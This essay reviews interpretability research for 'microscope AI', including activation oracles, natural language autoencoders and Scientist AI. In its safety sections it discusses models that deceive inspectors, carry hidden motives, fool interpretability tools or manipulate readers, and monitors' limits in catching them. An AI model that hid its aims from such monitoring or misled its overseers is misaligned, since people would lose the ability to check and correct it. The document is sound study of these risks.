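Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle is a lightly retrained copy of that model. They insert the activations into the oracle's prompt, next to a question in plain English. They trained the oracles on about a million examples to report the model's instructions, classify the text it was processing, and predict the words just before or after.

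A proper test of an oracle requires a fact that the model has learned but that appears nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Their test with invented people is closer to microscope AI. They trained models on biographies of 100 fictional characters, each with a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. They then showed a model only a character's name and asked the oracle about the rest. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and an untrained copy about 5%. The models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly, so the share of the gap closed was

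(14 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.12

An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These numbers may understate what oracles can do, because the models' knowledge was fragile. The models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions, so the activations may not have clearly contained the facts.

Oracles also guess without showing any doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found their stated confidence useless. One oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the question 20 times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Accuracy also rose, in some cases to more than double, when the oracle could choose from a list of 20 words, but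 people looking for unknown knowledge don't have such a list.

An oracle's failure to report a concept is also only weak evidence that the activations lack it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

Natural language autoencoders need neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the second turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for getting back to where it started, and the score is

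explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The pairs started from summaries written by Claude and scored 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. These scores measure variance, which is a poor guide to behaviour, as the swaps in GPT-4 showed, so they don't establish that a few paragraphs of English can hold most of what a model represents. Each description also covers only one layer at one point in a text. It can include what the model represents there, but not the method the model uses.

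To check that the descriptions were related to behaviour, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before Claude had written the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the original activation with the edited one did not change the rhyme.

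Anthropic already uses these translators to check models before release. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. An auditor with the translator, but no access to the training data, found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. Finding the motive is useful, but it is knowledge about the model. Few translator tests have covered what a model knows about the world, and the one with fictional biographies gave some of the weakest results.

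### Right theme, wrong names

The translators' descriptions contain a lot of made-up detail. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four translators that Anthropic had released for open models. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was about someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. Some of those claims may still be true of the model's internal state, which can include things the text doesn't mention.

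Yet the descriptions were informative. A separate model that read only the descriptions answered 79–86% of questions about features such as the text's topic and grammar. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

A description can be false and still identify the right thing. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. Šekrst and Geld make the same argument about natural language autoencoders. The autoencoders' training rewards any description that allows the right activation to be reconstructed, whether or not the description is true.

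*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how much information survives when one released translator puts activations into words. In all 320 comparisons, a description matched its own activation better than a description of another activation did. But when a description was compared with a copy in which one claim had been made false, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference could be chance. The translator's own second half scored the matches against the real activation, which a human reader never sees, so a person would presumably find it harder to tell the original from the altered copy.

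More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training went on, and Lek and colleagues, who trained new translators for three open models, found that false claims increased. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. For now, the sensible way to read the descriptions is to look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

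Bazzani and Mossing also have some of the best evidence that translation can bring out knowledge a model can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. Across 32 wordings of the question, it was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. Knowledge that a model seems unable to state may therefore be available by asking a stronger model, unless no stronger model exists.

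### Hypotheses, new words and lessons

Sparse autoencoders have been more useful for suggesting what to look for in data. Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues describe a three-step method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They used a language model to turn each text in a collection into a list of numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on those lists. They then used ordinary statistics to select the autoencoder's features that best predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline. Finally, a language model compared texts that activated a feature with texts that didn't, and described the difference in a sentence.

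That sentence is a hypothesis anyone can test on new texts. The method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, including new ones about headlines and about how Democrats and Republicans speak in Congress.

The testing is essential, because a description can fail even if the feature behind it is sound. If a feature has a correlation of *a* with the outcome, and its description has a correlation of *b* with the feature, the description's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

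*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8, the most likely result is about 0.24 if the description's errors are unrelated to the outcome. Without that assumption, the result could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81, so the description could even be negatively correlated with the outcome.

As with the Alzheimer's formula, researchers took candidates from the network's internals and tested them statistically. Peng, Movva and colleagues later argued that sparse autoencoders are best suited to finding such candidates. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a simple probe usually does better.

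Some machine concepts may not fit into a sentence, so Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed giving them new words. They train only the numbers that represent the new word, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged, until using the word produces the behaviour shown in a set of examples. They made words that control how long or how varied the model's answers are. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define such words. They tested each definition by substituting it for the word in a prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way.

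This is a better check than judging whether a definition sounds right. It also revealed what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but have the same effect on the model. A definition can therefore work on the machine without teaching a person anything. The researchers also chose the concepts in these experiments. For people to learn a concept that only the machine has, the machine would have to choose the examples, as in the AlphaZero study, and people would have to be able to learn from them.

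Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose having the model itself teach people in conversation, which they call agentic interpretability. They admit that this is hard to evaluate, because the lesson changes with each person's replies. It also counts as deployment, since people would act on what the model told them. The model could still teach people successfully even if it explained its own workings incorrectly. For example, someone could learn to add from Claude's mistaken account of how it adds.

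### Do concepts get clearer, then alien?

In 2019, Olah guessed that models' concepts get clearer as the models improve to about human level, and more alien after that. He expected them to get clearer at first because a better model has room for proper concepts in place of muddled ones.

One experiment on image networks counts against the claim of growing clarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a study in which people saw two images and had to pick which one activated a neuron more strongly. They did better with the original network than with a scaled-up one. But the study looked at single neurons, and a larger image network isn't necessarily closer to having human concepts.

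The evidence from the translators is mixed. The translator for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests. Among the four translators that Lek and colleagues examined, the share of unsupported claims fell from 93% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 76% for models with 27 and 70 billion. This fits Olah's expectation, but each translator is a copy of the model it reads, so larger models may just be better at writing descriptions.

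The evidence for the alien end of the curve is mainly anecdotal. Claude's method of adding numbers is strange as a whole, but each part is easy to understand, and the ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero also seemed to combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. Perhaps the parts stay understandable while their arrangement becomes foreign. The translators are badly suited to testing this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained theirs on Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, and penalised it for drifting from that style, so it would tend to describe an alien concept in familiar terms. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but nobody seems to have published a study of the concepts inside those models.

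### Reading the whole model

Many researchers have given up on fully reverse engineering a large model. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field he once hoped for was probably dead. He now favours methods that solve a practical problem, even if they explain only part of a model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that a model taking up terabytes is unlikely to reduce to anything a person could grasp, just as nobody expects a short list of mechanisms to explain the weather. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

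Results this autumn have favored the optimists. If Cammarata is right that people can read most neurons directly, researchers can avoid the losses that come with sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports this, finding that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. It reports more accurate replacements than transcoders gave with the same number of active parts, although some of the improvement may come from training the method directly on the model's final predictions.

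These advances would reduce the first loss, between activations and features, but would do less to reduce the amount of reading. Describing the 16 million features found in a single layer of GPT-4 in 20 words each would take 320 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person reading full time would need more than ten years to finish, and still wouldn't know how the features interact. Choosing a few hundred to read instead requires some idea of what to look for. Movva and Peng's method avoids this by selecting features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, but it works only where someone has recorded an outcome worth predicting.

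## Whether studying without deploying is safe, and whether it could compete

The main attraction of microscope AI is that studying a model should be much safer than using it. Microscope AI is meant for models powerful enough that people could reasonably worry about being misled or manipulated by them. Nobody worried that AlphaZero might be misleading the grandmasters or that the retinal network might be manipulating the ophthalmologists, because each network had only one narrow task.

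### The argument for safety

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out much of the reasoning in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), which is about building question-answering systems on top of a predictive model. Applied to Olah's plan, it goes like this:

1. The model takes no actions and gives no advice, so it can affect the world only through the people who study it.
2. Developers fix the training data in advance, hide parts of it, and adjust the model to guess those parts better. What people later read in the model has no effect on its score.
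3. Developers end the training before anyone acts on what they read, so the model can't adapt to its readers.
4. Training therefore doesn't favour internals that mislead or manipulate people.
5. People decide what to do with what they learn, and can check it first.

A chatbot trained on human ratings is different, because its score depends on how its answers affect the raters, and flattery can raise it.

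Byrnes also thought a predictor would not learn to make its future data easier to predict, for instance by getting its developers to feed it files full of zeros. When the model predicts an item wrongly, training changes it so that it would have predicted that item correctly. A habit that helped only with later items would therefore be as likely to disappear as to grow. He later added a note that he had become less confident of this.

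The model takes no actions because its developers have decided not to let it, and they can reverse that decision. Anyone who has the weights, including a thief or a new chief executive, can run the model and use its answers. Keeping a powerful model in a laboratory is safe only as long as its owners resist the temptation to use it.

### Readers who change what they read

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) shows what can go wrong if people act on a model's predictions while it is still learning. Suppose a model predicts share prices and investors secretly watch its internals. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up 90% of the time. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, and the price falls half the time. Predictions of a rise are right more often, so training pushes the model towards always predicting one. The model ends up making self-fulfilling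 prophecies, although nobody intended it to.

One of his remedies is to turn learning off permanently and then use the model as a microscope. That works for a single model, but people publish what they discover and act on it, and the results end up in the next model's training data. If developers retrain every few months, the share-price problem could return, only more slowly.

Developers can also reward a model for its effect on readers without meaning to. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors that a model trained to look right in an interpretability tool may end up fooling its users. Some versions of microscope AI call for a model that uses human concepts. If developers get one by rewarding internals that people find clear, they undermine the main reason for trusting those internals. Choosing the version of a model whose findings seem most impressive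 would have a similar but weaker effect.

### Prediction that involves planning

Hubinger doubts that prediction can be separated from optimization. For example, a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move very accurately probably has to do some of the grandmaster's searching. This seems harmless, because the search is for the move the grandmaster would choose. The danger would come from a model that searched for the output, or the internal pattern, that would best bring about some result in the world.

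Interpretability tools would have to tell these two kinds of search apart early enough. Hubinger points out that a model might begin optimizing and become deceptive before the tools could detect it. He has also argued that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. If so, an inspection that finds no sign of deception would be only weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

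*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a partial reply. It accepts that deception could in principle be indistinguishable from harmless noise in the weights, but argues that this doesn't mean ordinary training produces such networks. Training finds only algorithms it can reach by small improvements, and these may be easier to inspect than the worst case. This is reasonable, but it supports more research and can't establish that any particular model is safe.

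### Christiano's malign predictors

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has given a stranger reason for concern. Imagine a perfect predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to short ones. The weight it assigns to some data *x* is

weight of *x* = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over every program *p* that outputs *x*

where length is in bits, so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. This is called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior.

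Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They would then have a motive to control their universe's output, making its predictions accurate until a decision came up that they wanted to influence. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) argues that they could do this effectively. A program that predicts the data without such manipulation needs bits to specify where in its universe the data come from. The simulated beings can work out which data are worth predicting, so their program might be shorter.

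If this is right, a predictor could become more dangerous as it approached perfection. But no computer can calculate the universal prior, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the simulated beings couldn't calculate it either, so it is unclear how they would find out who is using it. Hubinger thinks practical approximations could be completely fine. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he did before, partly because the universal prior ignores that any real predictor is part of the world it predicts. He still has many reservations about the argument.

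No network that anyone could build soon is large enough to simulate a universe, so this argument is a weak reason to fear current models. But it does show that "it only predicts" is not enough by itself to establish that a model is safe. Someone has to show that the particular training method is safe.

### When another AI does the reading

A person would need more than ten years to read a single layer of GPT-4, so in practice other models will do most of the reading. People then act on what those models write, which means the describing models are deployed. Microscope AI therefore moves the problem of trust from the model under study to the models that describe it.

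The best current readers raise concerns. The translators that turn activations into English invent many details, and both they and activation oracles are retrained copies of the model they read. If the original had a hidden aim, its copy might have it too. A reader trained to write explanations that people like would also be rewarded for its effect on them, which Byrnes's argument rules out.

Researchers could use a weaker model that they have tested for years. It would be easier to trust, but it might miss anything new the stronger model had learned. They could also use several unrelated readers and keep only the claims they agree on, although models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

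### What fresh data can and can't catch

Testing claims on new data, as the retinal team did, works against deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. With the usual 5% threshold, about one false claim in 20 passes a test by luck, and about one in 400 passes two independent tests. A proof is better still, because a computer can check every step.

Some claims are much harder to check:

- **Claims that something is safe.** If nobody among *n* patients suffers a serious side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 patients.
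- **Claims about the distant future.** Hubinger notes, about a different proposal, that a bad idea can look excellent if it takes a long time to fail. A plan for pensions or the climate could take decades.
- **Claims about one-off events**, such as how a rival government would respond to an ultimatum.
- **Claims that are dangerous to test**, such as which mutations would make a virus spread faster.

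Testing also can't detect omissions. Researchers might find ten true facts about a drug in a model and miss an eleventh that would have stopped them from using the drug. The safety argument is therefore strongest for science and mathematics, where claims are easy to check, and weakest for strategy and politics, where people might most want help from a superhuman model.

### Why agents tend to win

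The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only inform people will lose to systems that act. Part of his case is about speed. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm, making the software ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.8, and even infinitely fast software could at most double its speed. The firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets better.

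People can also make the results worse. For some years the strongest chess teams combined a human with a program. But according to Branwen, by about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. A system that can act can also decide not to, so in principle it should never do worse than one that can't act. That reasoning assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useful, and it leaves out the harm an agent can do while it learns.

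Predictive training on fixed data still supplies much of what current language models know, so people could have plenty to study with a microscope. But Byrnes came to believe that human-level AI won't come from prediction alone and also needs reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. People can study a network trained with reinforcement learning without deploying it, as they did with AlphaZero. But its training rewarded it for getting results, which weakens the safety argument.

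Olah mostly agrees with Branwen. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thinks microscopes are unlikely to be competitive and puts most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. But he hasn't entirely given up hope that the field will change direction.

### Few decisions, or a large lead

Hubinger thought microscope AI might compete if advanced AI were mainly used to make a small number of very important decisions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020), he gives a chief executive's work as an example, and running a factory, which needs very fast responses, as a counterexample. People might also learn enough from microscope AI to build the next AI system safely.

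Whether better-informed people could compete with a deployed machine depends heavily on the type of decision. To use invented but plausible numbers, a person who takes 15 minutes over each decision makes 32 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes 10 seconds and runs around the clock makes 8,640, or 270 times as many, and a hundred copies make 864,000. People could not keep up at approving refunds or fixing software bugs, even if they were better informed.

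Suppose a company is deciding where to build a factory. A person would need two weeks to decide and construction would take two years, so an agent that decided instantly would shorten the project by only about 2%. If researchers first had to spend six months extracting the relevant knowledge from a model, the project would take about 27% longer than that of a rival using the agent, but they could reuse the knowledge for the next factory.

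Speed is then a minor problem, but the quality of decisions still matters. Say the executive chooses well 50% of the time and the model would choose well 90% of the time. If studying the model closed 29% of the gap, as in the AlphaZero experiment, the executive would rise to about 62%. Over ten decisions, the executive would make about six good ones and the model nine. The rival wouldn't need an agent to get this advantage, since its own executive could ask the model for advice. So even with few decisions to make, people would have to absorb most of what the model knows or have some other reason to refuse its advice.

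Hubinger's other condition was a large lead. If the leading group of AI developers were far ahead and had very good interpretability tools, it could use microscopes for a while without being overtaken, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe.

Neither condition holds in late 2026. Agents write most of the code at the leading laboratories and routinely complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They also do a growing share of AI research, which Hubinger had listed among the high-level work that a microscope might support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best openly available Chinese models are only months behind. The laboratories keep some of their strongest models unreleased but use them for their own research, which is still deployment. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone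 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build agents because customers want them.

Microscope AI could still be useful where understanding is the goal, as in much of science, or where the law requires a person to decide. Hubinger also mentions that people may pay extra for a human decision-maker, for example because a human is easier to negotiate with. A laboratory that restricted itself to these niches would fall behind one that didn't.

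### Is interpretability worth the effort?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) criticizes the research that microscope AI depends on. Neel Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. He argued more generally that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. For instance, he expected that anyone who discovered a deceptive model would do so by questioning it.

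He also doubted that a list of features could show whether a model is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. Worrying properties, such as skill at hacking, come from many harmless parts working together.

In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with judging new science this way, because breakthroughs open up possibilities very hard to imagine beforehand. That is true, but one could defend almost any research this way. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, gave a more specific answer in *Charbel-Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. He agreed that most published work was bad, which he blamed on researchers assuming that neurons are the natural units. A network can have more weights than it had training examples and still do well on new ones. According to Bushnaq, this is possible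 only if the algorithm it runs has a much shorter description than its weights. He expected that people would eventually find that description and write a language model as an ordinary program, without any training.

Bushnaq's argument suggests that a shorter description exists but, as with the chess tables, it can still be far too long for a person. He suggests setting aside the parts that only store facts and studying the rest. That would help, but for many purposes the stored facts are the knowledge people want.

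Later evidence counts partly against Segerie's view. In the debate he cited AlphaZero as a network in which researchers had found only concepts people already knew, but Schut and colleagues have since found some that appear new. Translators have also helped auditors find a model's hidden motive. But his general complaint still applies to microscope AI, because researchers have rarely compared what people learn from a model's internals with what they could learn from its answers.

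### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design called Scientist AI that keeps much of the safety argument but lets people use its outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by stating the probability that a claim is true.

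*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works this out in detail. Before training, a program rewrites ordinary text as records of who said what. "The vaccine is safe" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that the vaccine is safe", and the model estimates separately whether the vaccine is safe. The aim is for the model to explain what people say instead of imitating them and picking up their wish to survive or to please.

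Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers never reward or select a model for what its answers cause. This is a stricter and more carefully defined version of Byrnes's idea. The paper proves a bound:

chance of getting a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous models among models with similar training scores, and *C* is the factor by which training might favour the dangerous ones. If one model in a billion were dangerous and training favoured such models by a factor of no more than 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous model would be at most one in a million.

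Those numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harm. The proof therefore shows what has to be true for the design to be safe, but not that it is true. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents built around the model. Bengio and colleagues admit that the model could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

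Scientist AI avoids most of the transfer problem, because people can use its answers without learning what it knows. It could also compete better, because it can check an agent's actions without waiting for a person. If an agent proposed an action, such as installing a software patch, Scientist AI would block it when the estimated risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. One drawback is that people must trust the probabilities. Another is that someone could turn the model into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

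### Turning a network into verified code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro proposed a different compromise in 2023. Developers would let a neural network learn a task, use automated interpretability to extract what it had learned as ordinary code, and then discard the network. A computer would check a proof that the code meets a stated requirement. Even an untrustworthy AI could write the code and the proof, because checking a proof is simple and doesn't depend on who found it.

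Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in 2024 with a program called MIPS. They trained small networks on 62 tasks such as adding binary numbers. MIPS looked for a way to rewrite each network's activations as whole numbers or bits, worked out how these changed from one step to the next, and searched for the simplest formula that reproduced the changes. It turned 32 of the 62 networks into working Python programs. GPT-4 solved 30 of the same tasks by writing code directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

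MIPS extracted programs from a network's internals without needing a person to recognise the answer. But the tasks were tiny, and MIPS didn't prove that the programs were correct. Language models have also improved enormously since GPT-4 and can now write long programs and machine-checked proofs directly, so for tasks with an exact requirement, developers may have little reason to extract code from a network's weights.

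For many other tasks, nobody can write the requirement. A sorted list is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of a good translation or a safe medical decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar criticism of all plans that rely on formal safety specifications, because a complete specification might have to list an enormous number of unacceptable behaviours.

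| | What people use | What they have to trust | Who or what ends up with the competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Their own understanding | Whoever or whatever reads the internals, unless they can check the claims | People |
| Scientist AI | The model's probabilities | The training method and its assumptions | The model |
| Verified code | A program with a proof | The stated requirement and the proof checker | The program |

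### Knowledge nobody can take back

A company can monitor a deployed model, make it refuse certain questions or switch it off, but it can't do any of that with a published rule. If researchers studying a biological model found and published a short explanation of what makes a virus spread, anyone could use it from then on. The better microscope AI works, the more serious this problem becomes.

The same is true of knowledge about AI itself. Olah accepts that interpretability probably speeds up the development of more capable models, but he expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, because developers who understand their models should build them more carefully. Segerie is more worried. He thinks that if people could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code, they could improve it piece by piece, perhaps using an AI, and progress might become uncontrollably fast. Bushnaq, who wants to do almost exactly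 this kind of rewriting, said the danger was perhaps the point on which he and Segerie most agreed, and he declined to describe his method in public.
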